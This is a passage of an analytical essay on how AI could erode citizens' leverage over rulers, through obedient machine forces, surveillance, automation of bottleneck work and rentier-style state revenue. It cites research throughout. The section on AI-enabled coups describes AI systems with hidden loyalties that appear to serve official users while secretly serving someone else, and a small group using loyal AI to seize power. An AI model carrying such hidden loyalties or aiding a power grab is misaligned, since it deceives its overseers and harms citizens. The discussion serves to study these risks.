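| | All 20 units are human | Two units are human |
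|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary occasion** | 82% | 98% |
| **Huge crowd** | 1 in 38,000 | 35% |
| **Average over ten occasions** | 74% | 92% |

Machines make a modest difference on average, but during a mass uprising they raise an order's chance of success from almost zero to a third. A ruler who knows this has less reason to resign or negotiate when crowds gather.

The probabilities are invented, and real armies vary widely. The first soldiers joined Myanmar's civil disobedience movement less than a month after the coup of February 2021, alongside civil servants who refused to work for the generals (Kyed and Lynn, 2024, *Soldier Defection as a Revolutionary Strategy in Myanmar*). Thousands of soldiers and police eventually defected, but the army as a whole kept fighting.

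### Armies with one loyalty

Rulers have long tried to reduce the risk that their soldiers and police will refuse orders. They have hired foreigners, recruited police from one ethnic group to control another, and set up rival forces to watch the army. Many also fill the top posts with relatives and friends. Chin and colleagues find that major nonviolent uprisings are less likely against dictators who personally control the security forces, and that these forces are more likely to repress the uprisings that do occur. But even a commander related to the dictator depends on soldiers who may refuse to shoot.

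Machines could remove a ruler's remaining doubt about whether his forces will obey. In their April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list the singular loyalty of an AI workforce as one of three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power. A head of state could get this loyalty openly by insisting, in the name of discipline, that military AI follow the commander-in-chief's orders. No one would need to break a law until he gave an illegal order.

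The second danger is that an AI system could have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve its official users while secretly serving someone else. An army might then adopt the system without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis.

The third is exclusive access to AI capabilities. If a few people at a company or in a government controlled AI far better than anyone else's, they could use it to design weapons, plan strategy, break into computer systems, persuade the public and run the government after seizing power. Today a plotter has to recruit experts for this work, and any of them may reveal the plot. Thousands of copies of one AI system could do the work instead.

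The plotters' machines would not have to outnumber the human army. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers during a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another. Plotters who hold the broadcaster and look certain to win may therefore need few troops. A modest force of machines that everyone expects to keep following orders could also make the plotters look certain to win, and human units might then stand aside even if they disliked the coup.

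The argument assumes AI that at least matches top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyberattack. For a takeover by force, it also assumes machines that can replace soldiers. Since the report came out, AI agents have improved so much that they often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the report's assumptions about planning, hacking and office work look less remote. Replacing soldiers is still a real obstacle. Drones can find and kill people, but no army has machines that can search a building, guard prisoners and hold a city for months without infantry.

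### Surveillance before the crowd forms

Soldiers can check a ruler's power by refusing to fire on protesters. Surveillance can weaken that check even where every soldier is human, because a ruler who stops a protest from forming does not need troops to fire on it. In Sudan the army wavered only when the crowd reached its headquarters. If the police had identified and arrested the organisers in March, the soldiers might never have had to choose whether to fire.

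The cost of staff used to limit surveillance, because people had to steam open letters and listen to telephone calls. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of some 16 million people, yet it failed to prevent a revolution. AI systems can transcribe calls, read messages and match faces at a small fraction of the cost. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, notes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI could combine these records, which may seem harmless on their own, into a picture of anyone's life.

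The most direct evidence on AI and unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) compared local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems with news reports of unrest. Authorities bought more of the technology after local protests. To test whether it reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Good weather led to less additional unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. The result is consistent with the cameras deterring protest or helping police stop it early. However, news reports miss protests that censors hide, and places that bought cameras may have improved their policing in other ways.

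Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2021) found that digital surveillance in Chinese counties was associated with more arrests of activists and less spending on public goods. A government that can't tell opponents from supporters has to keep everyone fairly content. If surveillance lets it identify its opponents, it can arrest a few people and spend less on the rest.

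In Communist Poland, however, Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski (2022) found that communities with more secret police officers had more protests, though less sabotage. The officers' presence made people angry and gave them a reason to show their loyalties openly. A system that secretly reads messages might cause less anger than an officer who questions the neighbours, but the study covered only human officers and did not test this.

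Protest has become less successful since governments acquired these tools. Erica Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. Surveillance is one possible reason, but recent movements have also been smaller at their peak and have relied more on street demonstrations than on strikes, and rulers have learned from one another how to divide them.

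### What armed forces have automated

Armies in late 2026 use AI mostly to support people who make the decisions. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the US military's uses of Anthropic's Claude models. Weapons have gained some autonomy. In Ukraine, a pilot may choose a target, and software then guides the drone over the last stretch, where jamming would cut the radio link. A fully autonomous weapon would select and attack targets without a person.

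It is hard to say how many weapons already do this, because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). A government could truthfully deny having any under one definition while its critics count hundreds under another.

In June 2026 U.S. President Donald Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. That month a Senate committee approved draft rules that would require human supervision of machines and a way to stop them, but also urged the Defense Department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

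On 30 September the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, on the same level as the headquarters that direct American operations in Europe and the Pacific. It would bring scattered drone programmes together under one four-star officer and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

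A new unified command needs authority from Congress, but the memo that Vincent obtained says the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. The department also planned to tell the services by 4 December to set up careers in robotics, so the command would still need many people. Its purpose is to fight foreign enemies more cheaply, and nothing in the plan concerns protesters. The plan matters to the argument about obedience because one headquarters would direct weapons that need far fewer people to use them.

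Police have automated surveillance more than the use of force. Since 2018, officers in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones ahead of patrol cars to emergency calls, and other American departments have copied them. In 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead, but an officer made the decision and controlled the robot. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots for deadly force, then reversed the decision about a week later after a public outcry.

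### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US Defense Department are in the sharpest dispute so far over who may limit military AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it.

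Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's AI was not reliable enough for them. He also wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not exercise the judgment that professional troops show every day. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either point.

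Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, called the department's demand simple common sense. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a part in such decisions and that its two exceptions covered broad areas of use.

On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the 3 March designation two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds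 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A supplier's refusal partly replaces the check that soldiers' refusal once provided, and it comes earlier because the company rules out a kind of use before anyone gives an order. But the department can buy from a competitor, and Amodei says the department has decided to contract only with companies that accept any lawful use. One company's policy is therefore weak protection unless its rivals adopt it too.

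Parnell also has a serious point, because voters can, at least in principle, remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a firm with a veto over the army would hold a great deal of power. Yet the word "lawful" is a weak safeguard if the government's own lawyers decide what it means. Human soldiers and officers gave citizens a further check, because thousands of them each had to be willing to take part, and they did not share the commercial interests of a single employer.

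### Whether machines would obey

Machines need people to build, charge, repair and update them, and these people can refuse too. In the earlier example, adding three maintenance crews to the two human units lowers the chance that everyone obeys from 90 to 77 per cent. But a mechanic who changes a drone's battery may not know how the drone will be used, and never has to look at the crowd. A strike by mechanics also takes time to work, because machines that are already charged can still fly. The ruler can also choose a few hundred technicians more carefully than 100,000 conscripts.

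A foreign government or its companies could stop sending parts or software, which would restrain a small country more than a large one. This would help citizens only if the foreign supplier happened to take their side.

Malfunction and hacking give rulers a better reason to hesitate. Soldiers vary, so a mistake by one platoon seldom spreads to the others. Machines that run the same software can all fail in the same way at once, or be taken over by the same intruder. Generals who fear this may keep humans in charge of the most important weapons, or buy several unrelated systems. Plotters also benefit, since someone who broke into a single command system might gain control of an army without persuading any officers.

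Engineers could also build machines to refuse unlawful orders, and Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with coups. This might work better than relying on soldiers to refuse, because a machine has no family that a ruler can threaten, and engineers can test its refusals thousands of times before an army buys it. A force that would not fire on peaceful crowds, whoever gave the order, would protect citizens better than Sudan's army did.

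Such a machine would still have to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones, and coups often happen when that is in dispute. If two people each claim to have won the presidency and the courts disagree, a rule to obey the lawful president doesn't settle whom to obey. Whoever controls the software can also remove the refusals, and commanders have an honest military reason to want that, since a safeguard against tyranny can look to an army like a fault in a weapon. The majority in the Anthropic case took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

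Even perfectly obedient machines might be unable to govern a hostile country. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders humans would balk at and rulers may come to ignore mass protest. One commenter objects that drones are good at destroying things, but an occupation succeeds only when people accept the government. In his view, no practical number of robots could secure even a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the residents.

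The essay's defenders answer that a ruler might need only the mines, the power stations and the factories that make more robots, and could leave the rest of the country alone. Both sides seem to agree that force cannot make a modern workforce cooperate, but they disagree about whether the ruler would still need workers.

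## How the economy could stop needing human work

An engineer who hates the government can run a power station slowly and badly, and few guards could tell. As long as power stations need engineers, this gives workers some protection, even against a ruler with obedient machines.

People are economically necessary when civilisation would stop functioning without their work, because food, electricity or medicine would run out. Being necessary is different from having a job or money. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, but the country could not have fed itself if the rest had also stopped working. Medieval peasants were poor even though their society depended on their work. A rich person who lives off an inheritance may do no necessary work. A country could even have full employment and no necessary workers, if machines grew the food and ran the grid while people cooked,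 taught and played music for one another.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo suggests imagining that half of us stopped working. Today the economy would collapse, but in the economy he models, "we would not be missed".

### People and compute as substitutes

Restrepo, who has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, assumes that either people or compute (computing power) can do each kind of work. For a kind of work *ω*, the amount that gets done is

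$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

Here *L* is human labour, *Q* is the compute the economy devotes to this work, and *α* is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. If bookkeeping has an *α* of 100, then 1,000 units of compute do the work of ten bookkeepers. Until someone knows how to automate a task, its *α* is infinite. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge that makes *α* finite for every kind of work. With that knowledge, all work can be automated, though some of it may take a lot of compute.

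He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work an economy needs to keep growing. Under his exact definition, output can't grow without limit unless the amount of this work, or the value of an extra unit of it, does too. His examples include growing food, producing energy, delivering goods, doing science, and defending and policing the country. Supplementary work is everything else. Its amount and value can both stay limited while output keeps growing. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples.

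These lists are only illustrations, but most of the work that gives people leverage over a state is on the bottleneck list. The definition concerns growth, and an economy might grow well with fewer human judges even as citizens lost a place to contest what the government does.

Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work. Suppose an economy needs equal amounts of electricity and delivery, and its output is whichever is smaller. Machines run the power stations and people drive the vans. Compute grows until the power stations could supply 10,000 units, but the drivers can still deliver only 100, so output stays at 100. The owners of compute then move it from the power stations to delivery, because more compute there raises output even if machines are clumsy drivers that need a great deal of it. The proof covers a wide range of production functions, including this one.

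Restrepo argues that comparative advantage does not necessarily reserve any of this work for people. Economists might expect it to, because David Ricardo's principle says that trading partners gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively best. But the principle does not require both partners to specialise. When one is much larger, it ends up making both goods, because the smaller one can't supply enough of either. Some people may go on driving vans beside the machines, but the number of drivers no longer limits the economy.

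### Why wages survive and the labour share does not

Wages would stay above zero as long as compute is scarce. If renting the compute that can replace a driver costs $25 an hour, a firm would pay a person up to $25 an hour to drive, because hiring one frees the compute for another use.

The wages of musicians and waiters are capped in a similar way. If they rose above the cost of automating the work, firms would automate it. In Restrepo's model, people keep some supplementary jobs to themselves only because their labor costs less than the compute needed to replace it.

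In the long run, the real value of a unit of compute levels off, and wages level off with it, while output keeps growing in step with compute. The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, therefore falls. If total wages stay at 50 while output rises from 100 to 1,000 and then to 10,000, the labour share falls from 50 per cent to 5 and then to 0.5. Pay does not fall, but almost all the new income goes to the owners of compute.

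Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no automation. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to keep them from leaving. He acknowledges that the argument fails if other resources are scarce. The zone would need farmland and energy, and data centre owners might outbid the workers for both. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, that today's workers start from an economy that is already partly automated, so a comparison with an economy without automation does not show that they would gain.

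### How small the labour share could become

Restrepo gives an upper bound on the labour share. Let *H* be human compute, the machine computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and *Q* the computing power of all the machines. Then

$$\text{labour share} \leq \frac{H}{Q + H}$$

If ten billion people each count as 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, *H* is 10<sup>26</sup>. The bound is 50 per cent when machine compute is also 10<sup>26</sup>, and about 1 per cent when it is 10<sup>28</sup>.

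The world has far less than that. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI for July 2026. More than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, have a combined capacity equal to about 12 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total equivalent to around 44 million H100s. Each performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which gives a total near 4.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second per person, this equals the work of 4.4 million people, and the bound is 99.96 per cent, which rules out almost nothing.

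The result depends heavily on how much computing power one person is assumed to equal. Restrepo's figures range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, and some estimates of the brain's computing power go as low as 10<sup>13</sup>. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that AI compute keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year. That has been its rate since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

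| Operations a second per person | Bound in mid-2026 | Years until the bound is 50% | Years until the bound is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 69% | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 99.96% | 6.5 | 10.3 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | Over 99.999% | 10.3 | 14.2 |

Estimates about people that differ 100,000-fold move the dates by only about ten years, because compute is growing so fast. If compute doubled every five years instead, the same difference would move the dates by more than 80 years. Growth may already be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the figures in the middle row become roughly 8 and 13 years.

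The bound applies only once AI can do every kind of work, so none of these figures is a forecast of wages. Brain estimates are also only a stand-in for the compute the model refers to, which is the amount needed to replace a person in the most computationally demanding work that person does. They may be too high, because an accountant's brain also handles balance, digestion and face recognition, which an accounting program doesn't have to copy, or too low, because a badly designed program might use far more compute than the brain does.

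Better software changes the number too. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 were worth a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. A count of chips also leaves out how well they suit particular work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

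### What the result assumes

Restrepo's theorem assumes that AI can do all work, that compute grows without limit, and that competitive markets pay people and machines what they add to output. It describes where such an economy ends up but not how long that takes.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, and AI companies have kept their capacity growing largely by buying more chips. Ten more years of 3.3-fold annual growth would bring capacity to about 150,000 times today's level, and materials such as rare earths might run short first. People may also stay cheaper than machines long after machines can do the job. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of tasks that computer vision could already automate. Svanberg's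 team estimated that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Robots could also lag behind software. Restrepo covers physical work by defining *Q* as a bundle of compute and energy that controls machinery, but a robot also needs motors, hands and a factory to build it. If robots that can repair a power line arrive 20 years after software that can run a ministry, line workers stay necessary for those 20 years. Their pay would probably rise, because their work would limit how fast the rest of the economy could grow. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* predicts that truck drivers and dockers will protect office workers in the same way.

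Building AI currently creates a lot of work for people. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI, and 319,000 additional construction jobs tied to data centres. The two figures don't cancel out, because companies choose what to blame for layoffs, construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, and laid-off workers such as copywriters rarely become electricians.

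Slow robotics delays Restrepo's result, and AI research could shorten the delay. In the second part of his paper, compute also does the scientific work, so technology no longer depends on how many scientists a country can train. Output then grows at the rate

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where *g<sub>Q</sub>* is the growth rate of compute and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 10 per cent a year and *β* is 2, output grows by 15 per cent. This could continue even while the population shrank.

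Work is harder to automate when people want human company. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child a better diagnosis because a machine made it. Most would not, but the argument is weaker for sport because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, people watch athletes because they are human. They also show that output can grow without machines replacing athletes, as long as machines do enough other work to drive that growth alone.

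A preference for human workers affects the labour share more than it affects growth. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment, which Restrepo's assumption of constant returns to scale leaves out. If everyone insisted on human performers and teachers and always spent 30 per cent of their income on them, labour would keep about 30 per cent of national income however much compute there was. A high labour share would show that people still earn well, but they could be working in jobs that a government can easily do without, such as professional football, where a strike would not interrupt the electricity supply.

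Legislatures can keep people in work by requiring a human pilot, pharmacist or judge. Restrepo's model of a competitive economy has no such rules. These requirements could be valuable because a person in the post can still refuse an order. But pilots lose bargaining power once aircraft can fly themselves. If pilots strike today, the government has to negotiate or spend years training replacements. With self-flying aircraft, it could suspend the requirement until the strike ended.

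People could also live on income from capital. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns. Either could prevent poverty in an economy that pays little for work. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, would rather use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that a tight job market lets workers demand better wages and conditions. That holds when employers compete for staff they need, but a government that created the jobs for the workers' sake would lose less if they stopped working.

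Owning compute gives people more leverage than receiving a payment, because owners can refuse to rent it out. Widely held shares in data centres might therefore replace some of the leverage that work now provides. However, owners rely on courts and police to enforce their property rights, and a government with obedient police could rewrite those rights. Thompson and colleagues worry that ownership could instead stay concentrated, giving the shareholders of AI companies overwhelming political power. Workers have the best chance of winning broad ownership while employers and governments still need them.

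### What the labour market shows so far

The labour share in the United States was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent that quarter with no increase in hours worked, while real hourly pay grew at a rate of 1 per cent.

Most of the decline in labour's share of income came before AI agents. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by New York Fed economists in Liberty Street Economics, shows that the share stayed near 63 per cent through the late twentieth century and began a sustained fall in the early 2000s. After the pandemic it dropped a further 1.6 percentage points. The article finds that this last drop resembles those in previous business cycles and happened within industries, without any large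 shift towards industries that employ fewer people.

Tariffs may explain part of the recent fall in labour's share of income. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the official measure counts customs duties and similar taxes as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them. If workers get 60 and owners get 40, labour's share is 60 per cent. Adding 5 in new duties lowers it to about 57 per cent, even though workers and owners still split their income the same way. After removing these taxes, Prakken finds no fall between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and early 2026, though he expects AI agents to push the share down.

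A steady labour share, the share of income that goes to workers, would not prove that people were still secure. As long as people are needed for one bottleneck in production, growth makes their work there more valuable, and their pay can keep the labour share up until machines take over that work too.

Employment figures look weak but show no collapse. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, and unemployment stood at 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Irwin and Brown report that white-collar work has lost about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million. White-collar employment is 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, mainly because employers are hiring fewer people. The researchers who produced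 the figure caution that higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

The problem is most visible among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) summarises research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who track American payroll records. By June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the whole gap, because it shrinks when they account for education and some of the divergence began before AI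 was widely used.

In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has also fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, though total employment was no different at firms that use AI heavily than at other firms. In the United States, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly in the summer of 2026. These results can all be true, because a graduate who can't get a job in software may take one in a shop.

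So far, employers seem to be recruiting fewer beginners in some occupations, and AI is a plausible cause. Experienced staff still have work that relies on judgement they learned on the job. If firms stop training beginners, fewer people will have that judgement later. Government offices that stop recruiting before their machines are ready face a similar problem.

### What a strike would be worth

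Strikes show most clearly what workers lose when they are no longer needed. Before AGI, Restrepo's model can multiply the contributions of people and machines, so machines produce nothing without workers. After AGI, the model adds the two contributions, so machines can produce without workers. For example, if output before AGI is the square root of the product of machines and labour, labour receives half of national income.

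| | Output lost if half of all workers strike | Output lost if all workers strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Before AGI** | 29% | 100% |
| **After AGI, machine compute equals human compute** | 25% | 50% |
| **After AGI, machine compute is 100 times human compute** | 0.5% | 1% |

Workers earn half of national income in both of the first two rows, but a general strike stops all production in one and half of it in the other. Today's labour share therefore understates how much damage workers could do by striking. In the last row, an economy growing by 3 per cent a year would make up the loss from a permanent general strike in about four months.

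Workers' leverage might not decline smoothly. Restrepo distinguishes a transition limited by compute, in which change is gradual, from one limited by progress in algorithms, in which automation arrives in jumps. In the second case, some workers suddenly lose income, while those who do bottleneck work that machines can't yet do earn large premiums until that work is automated too. Workers in these bottleneck jobs would also have exceptional power to strike. A few thousand technicians who maintain chip factories or electricity grids might be able to halt a whole economy.

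Citizens in general might gain little from the technicians' ability to strike, because selectorate theory suggests that a ruler would buy off so small a group with high salaries. Strikes would also make it more urgent to automate the technicians' jobs. Union contracts that limit automation, like the American dockworkers', can slow this down, but the union must win those limits again each time the contract expires.

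Other ways of withdrawing cooperation would weaken too. Doctors who threaten to emigrate influence a budget only if the country cannot replace them. Consumers could still boycott a company, but their spending would matter less in an economy that mostly builds data centres and supplies governments. People no longer needed for production might win attention by blocking the road to a data centre, but police could remove them.

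Strikes also show more directly than the unemployment rate how much workers are needed. Economists could record how much normal service a port, hospital or power company maintains during a strike, and for how long. If a port that now loses 80 per cent of its traffic in a strike loses only 20 per cent in 2030, its dockers will have lost much of their leverage, even if they all still have jobs.

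## How governments could stop depending on citizens' taxes

Workers who can no longer stop a port by striking may still have some power over the government, because it is funded largely by taxes on their wages. Charles I of England tried to escape a similar dependence. He ruled without Parliament for eleven years, relying on customs duties, fines and ship money, a levy he extended from the ports to the whole country. In 1640 he needed far more money for a war against the Scots and had to call Parliament back. Its members refused to grant the money until he dealt with their grievances.

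Modern taxpayers rarely refuse to pay outright, since employers usually deduct income tax from wages. But people can work less, ask to be paid in cash, move their savings abroad or emigrate. Suppose 80% of a government's revenue depends on citizens' work, through taxes on wages and on what people buy with them. If people withhold half of that, the government loses 40% of its revenue and soon can't pay its staff. If only 10% depends on work, the government loses 5% from the same refusal, which it can borrow, and it would lose no more than 10% even if everyone stopped working.

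Taxation does not always lead to representation, however. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes conflicting research on the Middle East. Jill Crystal found that the discovery of oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to local merchants. Laurie Brand found that people in Jordan pressed harder for representation after foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxes had ever made people in the region demand democracy, though heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside.

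### Rentier states

In economics, a rent is income beyond what it costs to produce something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran gave the term "rentier state" its current meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from abroad. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* recounts Mahdavy's observation that such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, which leaves it freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

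Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed this remark into a theory in *The Rentier State* (1987). Beblawi added the conditions that the state receives the rents directly and that only a few people produce them, while everyone else distributes or spends them. Luciani contrasted states that have to raise money from a productive economy with "allocation states", whose main job is to hand money out. Scholars later summed up the theory as "no representation without taxation", reversing the American revolutionaries' slogan.

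Beblawi's condition about the number of producers matters as much as the money. A country that depends on income from coffee needs thousands of farmers, who can stop picking, while one that depends on oil needs only some engineers, a pipeline and a port.

Ross distinguishes several ways oil money could protect a ruler. Low taxes give people less reason to demand a say, and generous spending buys their goodwill. The government can also use its money to keep independent businesses and associations from forming, or to pay for larger security forces. Finally, an economy that grows by pumping oil may never create the educated, specialised workforce that has bargaining power elsewhere.

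### Income from AI as a new kind of oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI able to replace most workers would put governments in the position of oil states. Such AI, like oil, takes a lot of capital to produce, and a few companies and states would probably control it. Governments now pay for schools, roads and reliable courts partly because these make workers more productive, and productive workers pay more tax. If machines did the work, that return would disappear. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have less reason to fund the schools.

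A government could become less dependent on its citizens without changing its tax rates. In this invented example, national income doubles while workers' share of it shrinks, as Restrepo's model of the labour share predicts. The government taxes work at 30 per cent and all other income at 15 per cent throughout.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Income from work** | 60 | 40 |
| **Other income** | 40 | 160 |
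| **Tax on work** | 18 | 12 |
| **Tax on other income** | 6 | 24 |
| **Total revenue** | 24 | 36 |
| **Share of revenue that depends on work** | 75% | 33% |

The government's revenue has risen by half, so the finance minister has no reason to think anything is wrong. But if workers withheld half their taxes, the government would now lose a sixth of its revenue, compared with more than a third before.

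Drago and Laine suggest tracking where states get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to take hold as other countries' figures start to resemble those of resource-rich states. The measure would give some warning, but it cannot show how a government will behave, since it groups Norway, one of the world's most democratic countries, with Saudi Arabia. Companies that employ many people also pay corporate taxes, so a better measure would be the share of revenue that a government would still collect during a general strike.

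### Whether oil holds back democracy

The comparison with oil supports a prediction only if oil has actually harmed democracy, which researchers have debated for more than twenty years. Ross tested the idea with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He compared each country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, with its democracy score five years later, controlling for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, OECD membership and worldwide trends. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

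Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits Beblawi's theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private producers. Ross also found that governments were more democratic when more of their revenue came from taxes on goods, incomes and profits. When he added this share of revenue to the model, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 per cent, so taxation may explain part of the effect. But the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he compared democracy scores with taxes from two or three years earlier.

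Countries with oil may also differ from other countries in ways that no model includes, such as how colonial powers drew their borders. Economists deal with this with fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect when he used them.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based a much larger challenge on the same point in 2011. They used data going back to 1800, with fixed effects for countries and years, and found no sign that oil or mineral wealth made countries less democratic. They also plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on such resources. Only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

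Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before about 1980 and wrong about the years since. The 53 histories lacked a comparison group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil became much more so. Countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often as those with it. The change around 1980 also appeared in models with fixed effects.

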